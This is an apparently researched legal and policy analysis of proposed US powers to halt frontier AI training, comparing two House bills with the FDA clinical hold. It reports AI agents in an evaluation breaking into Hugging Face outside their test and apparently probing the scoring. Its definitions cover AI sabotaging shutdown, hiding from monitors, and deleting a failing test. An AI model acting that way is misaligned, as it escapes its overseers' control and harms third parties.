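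A tamper-resistant cap would be stronger but would take longer to build, because the hardware would need several years of research. A secure processor attached to each chip would count the chip's operations and stop a run that reached the limit. Another proposal would encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them. This could prevent an unauthorised release, but the developer could still use the model internally.

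The paper also considers limiting how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs need thousands of them to work closely together. It is sceptical of this idea because DeepMind researchers have trained models across separate groups of chips with about one-hundredth of the usual data capacity between them. Faster progress in this kind of training would also make it easier to hide a large run in several small data centres.

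Offline licensing would also suit a national pause, despite its international setting. A statute could require it for new chips in large American data centres, and a regulator could then refuse renewals without first finding each training run. But a chip's budget applies to whatever its owner does with it, so unless the licence could distinguish between uses, refusing renewal could stop a hospital's existing model along with a dangerous training run.

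### Getting below or around the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If, for illustration, the number needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. At any steady rate of decline, a fixed threshold would eventually miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

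The FRONTIER Act would make this problem hard to fix. It requires the responsible Commerce official to review the thresholds every two years and consider improvements in efficiency, but it allows only increases. One argument for this restriction is that it stops an agency from extending its own authority to smaller companies. The agency can still raise the thresholds to release developers from the law when large runs become routine and harmless. But if smaller models became dangerous, the official would have to ask Congress to lower the thresholds. Allowing the official to lower them to a fixed minimum, such as 10^25 operations, would protect small developers and still leave some room to respond.

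Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold when a new model matches the previous best on a broad set of ability tests while using less computing power. This is a better use of tests than relying on them to find every danger, though the panel would need a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

A developer could also split a run with another company. In the example, one company might stop after the first phase, at 9 × 10^25 operations, and sell the weights to another for reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act counts later training that "the developer" applies to an earlier model, but does not clearly explain how to count work by two unrelated developers. If the second company's total excludes the first phase, companies can avoid the threshold by splitting the work. If the total includes the first phase, a student who briefly fine-tunes a downloaded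 model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would count as having produced a frontier model. A better rule would combine the work of companies acting under a common plan and exempt small changes by anyone else.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, creates a similar problem. The bill does not expressly count the large model's computing power towards the small one's total. An emergency order would extend to later models trained substantially on the outputs of the model it names, but this provision has no effect until an order is issued.

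Foreign developers are harder to reach. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so it could apply to a Chinese or French developer that sells access to Americans. A laboratory with no American customers, chips or staff could probably ignore the law. The AI Kill Switch Act allows investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law", but American investigators generally need another government's permission to inspect a data centre on its territory.

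The United States influences those developers mainly through the supply of chips. On 16 November, Commerce issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Existing export policy was looser than a pause would need. According to Lau and colleagues, by 11 May Commerce had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. At the speed assumed in the example, and with no loss of efficiency, Tencent's chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days.

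## Writing the halt order

Once an agency has found a dangerous project, it has to write an order that engineers can follow and a court will enforce. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would authorise such orders. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

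The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The table compares both with the FDA's clinical hold.

| Clause | Clinical hold | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Sponsor reports in 7 or 15 days | Developer reports in 72 hours, and a licensed verifier refers imminent risks in 72 hours | Company reports in 15 days |
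| Finding | Unreasonable risk to people in the trial, or too little information to assess it | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
| Activities | Giving the drug to people | Development, deployment and internal use | Running systems and access to them |
| Notice | Discussion first, unless the danger is immediate and serious | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | None |
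| Duration | Until the FDA lifts it | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit |
| Burden of proof | Sponsor must resolve the problem | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" | No clause |
| Review | Reconsideration inside the FDA | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request, then a district court | Petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalties | Loss of the IND, and court action | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison | Up to $20 million a day |
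| Release | FDA answers a complete response in 30 days | Secretary answers an application in 14 days and must lift the order once its criteria are met | No clause |

### What officials would have to find

The FDA can impose a hold because a sponsor has supplied too little information. Neither bill contains an equivalent ground.

To issue a halt order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, and an imminent one as "present or impending". Read literally, those words describe when the risk exists, and a model that could plausibly cause a disaster in 2030 creates a risk today, so the power would be very wide. A developer would answer that "imminent" must refer to the harm, since Congress would otherwise have left the word out, and that reading would make the power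 very narrow. A drafter could settle the question by stating how soon the harm has to be possible.

Before making a final order, the Secretary must write down the facts and the main reasons for it. If Commerce has published methods for judging these risks, it must also apply them to the developer in a technical assessment. Commerce can avoid the assessment by never publishing any methods, so the clause gives it an incentive to leave developers unsure how it will judge their risks.

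The July text also leaves a gap when a developer's safety is poor but disaster is not imminent. Licensed verifiers would judge the largest developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer fails this test but no disaster is imminent, it must describe what it has done or will do in response. It has no express duty to carry out the verifier's recommendations, however, and Commerce can't use section 8. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix such failures earlier. Fathom has an interest in a larger role for verifiers, but it is right about the gap. Congress could fill it with a ground like the FDA's, letting Commerce suspend an activity when the developer has not supplied enough information to assess the risk.

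The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold for harm but requires something to have gone wrong already. An order depends on a "covered incident", which has four forms:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
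- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but only one of the four forms in the definition requires any harm. On a literal reading, the last form covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted it to fix the bug. Homeland Security could not shut down a major product over that, because its order must be proportionate to the incident. But the definition would require companies to report a huge number of trivial errors, and officials might miss serious incidents among them.

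### How officials would hear of a danger

Like the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it reasonably believes one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours from discovering it to tell a law enforcement agency. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody is hurt. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois count them only after a death or injury, so Commerce would receive reports of many more near misses than the states will.

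The verifiers that the largest developers must hire would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The clock starts only when the verifier itself determines that such a risk exists, and the FDA's 15-day deadline for sponsors has the same weakness. A verifier that ignored the duty could lose its licence, though the bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

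The Secretary could issue emergency orders as soon as the bill became law, but the reports would start later. Commerce has 180 days to set up the system for incident reports and write the rules for licensing verifiers. The largest developers then have up to a year to hire a verifier, starting from the day Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client. The first referral might come about 18 months after enactment. Incident reports go to an under secretary, who has no duty to pass them to the Secretary, and Section 8 does not give the Secretary power to subpoena more information.

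The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, gives companies 15 days to report, long enough for an agent to do a great deal of damage, but Homeland Security could demand documents and testimony under oath.

### What each order could stop

Section 8 expressly covers development, so the Secretary of Commerce could stop a training run if the model met the bill's definition. The order could also be limited to particular people, purposes or means of access, or depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, Commerce could forbid reinforcement learning with live internet access until the developer had isolated the test network, while allowing all its other training to continue. The wording of OpenAI's September pause left it unclear how much training had stopped, and an order this specific would avoid that problem.

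The AI Kill Switch Act lists four actions: stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting a system down. All four concern a system that is already running. Homeland Security could argue that its power is wider, because the bill says only that an order "may include" these actions. A court would probably conclude from the list, and from the bill's revenue-based coverage test, that Congress had products in mind. Adding "suspend training or modification of such technology" to the list would remove that doubt, but a new model with no revenue would still fall outside the bill.

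The AI Kill Switch Act has one useful clause that section 8 lacks, which requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records). Without such a duty, a developer could delete the evidence of what went wrong and truthfully report that the model no longer existed.

### The clocks in section 8

The FRONTIER Act would allow two kinds of emergency order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it. A final order needs the full written finding, and the Secretary can issue it only while a provisional order is in force.

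Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, which leaves five days to issue a final one. A final order issued on 14 April would last until 13 July unless the Secretary renewed it.

A developer can shorten this timetable by asking for a hearing, because the provisional order ends seven days after the hearing decision, if that comes before the 45-day limit. A developer that asked for a hearing on 1 March would be entitled to a decision by 31 March, and the order would lapse on 7 April, after 37 days.

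A late decision is the worst case for the government. Once a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is decided. If Commerce hasn't decided by 15 April, the provisional order lapses, the developer can start again, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. An understaffed department could lose its power over a dangerous model by missing one deadline, whereas a trial on clinical hold stays on hold when the FDA is late. A petition under the AI Kill Switch Act also fails automatically if Homeland Security does not answer within five days.

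If the Secretary misses the deadline, the law could extend the provisional order for a further 14 days while a judge decides whether it should stay in force. This would give the developer a quick chance to have the order lifted, and would prevent the danger from returning simply because of an administrative delay.

### One order for a whole class

Neither bill would let an official halt a class of projects with a single order. Section 8 authorises an order against "a frontier developer's" work on a frontier model, after a finding about "that model". Each order must name the developer and the model or models. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and helps to break it. Commerce could therefore prevent a cloud company from renting out chips for a suspended run, but that order would not bind an independent competitor doing the same kind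 of training.

The Secretary could send parallel orders, as the FDA did in 2003. If six developers were using the same risky training method, Commerce could serve six provisional orders in a day, based on the same evidence. Within 45 days, it would need to make six written findings and might have to hold six hearings. If it finished only five in time, the sixth developer could resume training while its competitors remained under orders. The FDA faced a similar burden with 27 trials, but it only had to find a gap in each sponsor's safety information, whereas Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophe in each of the six cases.

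Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security usually could not issue even parallel orders. It can issue an order only after an incident, and only to "the covered entity at issue". If one company's system sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, Homeland Security could act against that company and perhaps against others that host the same system. A competitor whose system had the same flaw but had not yet shown it could continue. None of the 27 trials in 2003 had reported a leukaemia caused by the treatment, so a similar rule would have left all of them running.

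To permit a class-wide halt, Congress could add a clause like this one to section 8:

> The Secretary may issue one order to all frontier developers that use a specified training method, tool or form of access if the Secretary finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk whichever developer uses it. The Secretary shall release from the order any developer that shows that it does not use that method, tool or form of access, or that its safeguards remove the risk.

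Congress would also have to change the clause requiring each order to name a developer, and provide for the order's publication, so that it applied to developers unknown to Commerce. A single hearing would address the common danger, and hearings for individual developers would cover only whether the developer belonged to the class and whether its safeguards worked. The AI Kill Switch Act would need a wider change. Its orders would have to apply to any covered company whose system shares the feature that caused the incident, and to likely incidents as well as those that have happened.

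A class order would sometimes stop a careful developer because of a careless one, and the release clause reduces that harm only if Commerce decides quickly. But developers might find an order that binds all of them easier to accept than one that stops them alone.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each power

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced ...", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

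OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and OpenAI's discovery of its own role to 20 July. OpenAI had wanted the agents to hack, but not to attack a real company. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

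| Question | A copy of the clinical hold | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would OpenAI have had to report it? | No, unless it had already filed to release the model | Probably, by 23 July | Probably not |
| Could officials have issued an order? | No | Possibly, by forecasting much greater harm | Probably not |
| What could they have stopped? | The model's later release | Tests, other internal use and further training | Nothing, unless the model counted as part of an existing product |

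An exact copy of the clinical hold would not have covered the incident, because the FDA's rules don't apply to laboratory work and its main test protects only people in the trial. If the law had treated a model's first run on a network as its first exposure to people, OpenAI would have had to file a plan first. The regulator could then have stopped the tests by telephone on 20 July, on the ground that the plan no longer described the risk accurately.

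Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control. The bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that the agents were following an instruction to exploit computers. That argument is weak because the agents had attacked a target outside the test. OpenAI would not have been excused from reporting because the incident arose during a test, since the bill excludes tests only for incidents in which a model deceives its own developer. A 72-hour reporting period starting on 20 July would have ended on 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced both bills.

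An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The break-in was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, a kind of conduct listed in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. But the Secretary would also have had to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary might have reasoned that agents able to break into Hugging Face could break into a hospital network next. That seems enough for the preliminary determination a provisional order requires. A final order would have been doubtful if OpenAI had secured its test network by then.

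The AI Kill Switch Act presents two obstacles to a halt order. Its definition of a covered incident excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Homeland Security could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment that is part of the bill's definition of red-teaming, but OpenAI could still rely on "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The bill's revenue test is the harder obstacle, because an unreleased model fails it unless Homeland Security treats the model as part of an existing product.

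Both problems are easy to fix. The bill could exclude only incidents that remain inside an isolated test environment, and it could cover any large enough system that a company runs, whether or not the company sells it. The listed actions would have suited this case, because stopping inference would have stopped the agents.

None of these powers would have interrupted the attack, which ended a week before OpenAI discovered its part in it. An order could only have prevented a repeat. OpenAI later paused some training voluntarily, but under an order it would not have been the one to decide what to pause and when to resume.

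### What defiance would cost

A developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days would face a civil penalty of up to $450 million under the FRONTIER Act. For ignoring an AI Kill Switch order for the same period, the maximum penalty would be $900 million. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That figure, which is unaudited and may be wrong, works out to about $192 million a day.

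| Days of defiance | FRONTIER Act, $10 million a day | AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day | OpenAI's reported revenue, unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | $450 million | $900 million | $8.6 billion |
| 90 | $900 million | $1.8 billion | $17.3 billion |
| 135 | $1.35 billion | $2.7 billion | $25.9 billion |

At that rate, OpenAI would take in $10 million in about 75 minutes. A developer with $50 million in annual revenue would need 73 days. A $10 million fine could ruin a small developer, while a large one could treat it as an operating cost. A penalty set at the greater of a fixed sum and a share of daily worldwide revenue would affect developers more evenly.

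Revenue is only a rough guide to whether a company would obey. Shutting down a popular product would cost the company far more in lost sales than either fine, so the company could profit by defying the order if fines were the only sanction. An order to stop training an unreleased model would not reduce sales at first, but the company would lose its lead over competitors, which outsiders cannot easily value.

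The fines could also be larger or smaller than those in the table. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million fine applies to each violation, and a court might count three broken restrictions as three violations a day. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security must offer a hearing before it imposes a fine. The bill also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company could blame a faulty shutdown mechanism, keep its system running for 30 days and claim it owed none of the $600 million. Congress should exempt emergency orders from the 30-day clause.

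The FRONTIER Act's other sanctions are probably stronger than its fines. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years, and an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. If the Attorney General shows that a person has violated an order or is about to, the court must issue an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty, though Homeland Security can ask the Attorney General to sue.

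### Ending an order

Section 8 sets out a good basic procedure for lifting an order. Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer in writing within 14 days. The Secretary can also lift part of an order, much as the FDA can release one dose of a drug and keep another on hold.

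The criteria for resuming tests would need care. After the Hugging Face break-in, an obvious condition would have been proof that agents could no longer escape. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1 percent chance of escaping, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would escape would be 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance per agent is below 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no escape. Even that result would understate the risk from agents that share what they learn, as these did. The tests should therefore use as many agents as the developer plans to run, and someone the developer didn't choose should check the results. Section 8 allows such conditions but doesn't require an independent check.

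Automatic expiry protects a developer from officials who forget about an order or keep it as a punishment. It also lets a dangerous project restart even if no one has found it safe. A developer might keep its chips ready and wait, especially if it expected a more sympathetic Secretary within 90 days.

The renewal clause in section 8 makes this worse. To renew an order, the Secretary must find, on the facts at that time, that the developer's work "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a suspended model presents no such risk because it isn't running. The clause on lifting orders avoids this problem because its test is what would happen if the Secretary withdrew the order. Congress should use the same test for renewals and final orders.

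The AI Kill Switch Act has neither an expiry date nor a procedure for lifting an order. A company has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider and 60 days to go to the appeals court. After that, the bill gives the company no way to show that it has fixed the problem. Homeland Security could presumably withdraw its order, but it would have no duty to. An official who restored a system that then caused harm would take the blame.

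An order that never ends would discourage a company from repairing its model, since a repair would not lift the order. The company might instead fine-tune the model, release it under another name and argue that the order did not cover it. Under section 8, an order normally applies to modified versions too, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause.

A workable order would stay in force until the developer met written criteria, but the agency would have to justify it again every 90 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would continue for a short fixed period while a judge decided whether it should remain in force.

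### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the July text would also preempt some state laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of the laws this section targets.

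The wording may not achieve that. California could argue that SB 53 imposes no "new" obligations because it was in force before the federal bill. If the clause did work as its sponsors intended, it would take effect without delay, but the federal system for incident reports could take 180 days to set up, and developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. For several months, the states and Commerce might both lack the reports that would justify a halt. Congress could close this gap by delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty begins.

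Section 9 does not expressly prevent a state from creating its own power to halt training. But it covers rules that require an outside body's certification or approval for training, so a state licensing system based on outside audits would probably fail.

The dispute began with the June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted a wider range of state laws on model development than the July clause, but only for three years, while the July clause is permanent. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, warned that a patchwork of 50 state laws would make the US fall behind China. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that states had protected the public from technology companies while Congress stalled. In the Washington Examiner's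 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Houchin's argument has some force for reporting, because a developer dealing with an emergency should not have to fill in four different forms. A shared form would solve that problem and still let states ask for more information. Carson's argument looks stronger until Congress passes a law.

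The bill would also restrict other federal officials, including the president. Section 8 would be the only lawful way to limit a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat its June order against Anthropic on that ground, Commerce would have to give reasons, state how the order could end and offer a hearing. It might try to avoid those duties by citing a different ground, such as foreign espionage.

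This clause could also override part of the AI Kill Switch Act. Under section 8, no other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly refers to that section, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company under a Homeland Security order could argue that the order was unenforceable because officials had really acted to prevent a catastrophe. Adding a one-line reference to section 8 in the AI Kill Switch Act would prevent that dispute.

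### Where the bills stand

As of early December 2026, neither bill had become law. The FRONTIER Act is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the pieces of his AI package could reach the House floor together in December. A few days earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had insisted that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN.

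Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. According to her summary of 19 November, the new version would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal rules and displace only weaker ones, but Broadband Breakfast found that no bill text had followed by 26 November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The clauses of section 8 may therefore change, and a drafter should check the new text before borrowing from them.

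Lieu has taken a similar position on state law. He accepts that federal rules may displace state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard, but he opposes a federal ceiling. He and his fellow chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the June draft as one that "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

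The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the election and the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Moran, his Republican co-author, helps lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members, which may win the bill some support in both parties.

If the bills lapse in January, Lieu will be better placed to reintroduce his, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a halt power and every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

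## Whether a pause would survive in court

A developer ordered to halt training could ask a federal judge the same day to block the order, and the judge would ask which law authorised it. The order would probably fail if it relied on an old statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, but it would have a good chance of surviving under a new statute that expressly covered training. Even then, a long pause without prompt review would be harder to defend.

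### Gene therapy, tobacco and old laws

The FDA's 1993 notice applied existing drug law to gene therapy, and that interpretation lasted. Three years later the agency tried to apply existing law to tobacco too. It classed nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, because the legal definition covers products intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The Supreme Court rejected this reading by 5 votes to 4 in FDA v. Brown & Williamson (2000).

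The majority thought the tobacco rule did not fit the rest of the law. The FDA had found cigarettes dangerous, and the drug law would have required it to ban a product it could not find safe. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, and for decades the FDA had told Congress that it lacked this power. The majority did not believe that Congress had given the FDA power over such an important industry "in so cryptic a fashion". The four dissenters replied that the definition plainly covered nicotine and that the law's purpose was to protect health.

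Gene therapy raised none of these problems. Its sponsors offered it as a treatment, the FDA could allow trials without banning the product, and Congress had not passed a separate set of laws for it.

Courts have since accepted similar reasoning about stem cells. In United States v. Regenerative Sciences (2014), a Colorado clinic had grown patients' own stem cells in a laboratory, mixed them with an antibiotic and injected them into injured joints. The clinic argued that this was the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the mixture was a drug and a biologic, and upheld an injunction against the clinic. In United States v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed a trial judge who had sided with clinics that gave patients cells from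 their own fat. It held that the statute's definition of a drug covered the cells.

The second stem-cell ruling came three months after the Supreme Court made such cases harder for agencies to win. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) ended that practice. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency. The FDA still won the stem-cell case because its argument rested on the words of the law.

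### Major questions and emergency powers

The tobacco case became a foundation of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance needs more than a plausible reading of an old law. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used clause of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against the agency because it lacked "clear congressional authorization". Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that Congress writes broad laws so that agencies can deal with problems it cannot foresee.

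In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise tariffs (Arnold & Porter, *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*, 2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the Act, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits.

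The six justices agreed on the text, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, according to Venable (2026). Roberts wrote that "there is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", as Reason (2026) reported. That passage had three votes, so lower courts don't have to follow it. This should give an administration little comfort, because the government also lost under the ordinary reading of the text that the other three justices preferred.

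An attempt to halt AI training under an old law would look more like the tobacco rule than the gene therapy notice. The AI industry is very large, and Congress is debating whether to create the power to do so. The Commerce Department has also advised three times that remote use of cloud software is not an export, much as the FDA once said it had no power over tobacco. The match isn't exact, because Congress has not passed frontier AI laws comparable to its six tobacco laws, and unpassed bills are weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. But the government would still have to find a law that authorised the halt.

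The government's best argument would be that Congress deliberately writes emergency laws broadly, and that stopping one training run for a few weeks is a much smaller step than reorganising the power industry. The strength of that argument would depend on the statute. The emergency powers act lets the president "prohibit" certain foreign transactions, so banning such a transaction fits the text better than a tariff did, but the act would not cover a purely domestic run.

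The Defense Production Act is an even poorer fit. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) argues that the Act exists to secure supplies, and that President Biden exceeded it by requiring AI developers to file reports. LawAI doubted the legal argument that the Act covers production but not restriction. That disagreement was about reporting, but an order to stop work is much further from the Act's purpose. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act more conventionally, to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's restrictions.

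An administration relying only on old statutes could improve its odds in court by ordering as little as possible. An order that covered one foreign transaction for a fixed period, with written findings, would be easier to defend than a general pause. Declaring an emergency would not be enough. On 4 December the D.C. Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling against an Energy Department emergency order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open (Goldberg 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*).

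### Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply-chain label

Judges have already disagreed about how far national security excuses government action against an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. Anthropic challenged one label in a California trial court and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

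Anthropic won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded the statute. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. MeriTalk reported that Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier.

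On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not require malice. It attributed the label to the failed contract talks and found no causal connection to the company's speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises this reasoning and points out that it conflicts with Lin's findings.

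Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The D.C. Circuit case is unfinished. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the California injunction blocks one label and the other remains in force.

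Neither case is about training, but they show how much depends on a statute's exact words, since much the same facts produced opposite results under two laws. They also show that a halt order would need technical findings about the model, written before the order. Those findings would make it harder for a developer to argue that officials were punishing it for its opinions.

### The challenge to the June order

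No public ruling has settled whether the June 2026 export-control order was lawful. The government can argue that withdrawing the order made Legion's suit moot (no longer a live dispute). Legion could answer that a defendant cannot end a case just by stopping the disputed conduct if it might start again. Kessler's warning that his bureau could restrict other developers' models would support Legion's argument.

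The export control statute also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies. A new challenger would therefore have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, and courts rarely accept the second argument. Lin rejected a claim of that kind even while ruling for Anthropic on most others. A pause with a weak legal basis might survive because few companies could get a court to examine it. Congress could prevent that by passing a new pause law that makes orders reviewable under the ordinary rules.

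### Is training a model protected speech?

A new statute could supply the authority for a pause, so a developer's lawyers would challenge it on constitutional grounds, probably starting with the First Amendment, which protects some computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code was expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Rinehart calls Bernstein's case the benchmark, but its authority is limited because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

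Junger v. Daley (2000) is firmer authority. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also recognised that code makes computers do things and that the government may have good reason to regulate those effects. Under the test it described, a rule can stand if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

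A developer could argue that training is a step in producing speech, as printing is. The Supreme Court has struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, so a law can violate the First Amendment even if it doesn't regulate what is published. Rinehart also cites John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who sees a good but untested argument for a constitutional right to train a large model on lawfully obtained data.

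The government would reply that training is mainly the operation of a machine. As LawAI explains, weights control what a computer does, and people cannot read them the way they read source code. A pause based on a model's ability to attack computer networks would not depend on what anyone was saying. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing TikTok's sale affected speech, but unanimously upheld it on national security grounds.

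The government's argument seems stronger for training and internal use than for publishing open weights, since a researcher who posts a model alongside a paper is doing something close to what Bernstein wanted to do. The argument would be weakest if officials could stop a model because of its political answers, as they can under China's pre-launch tests.

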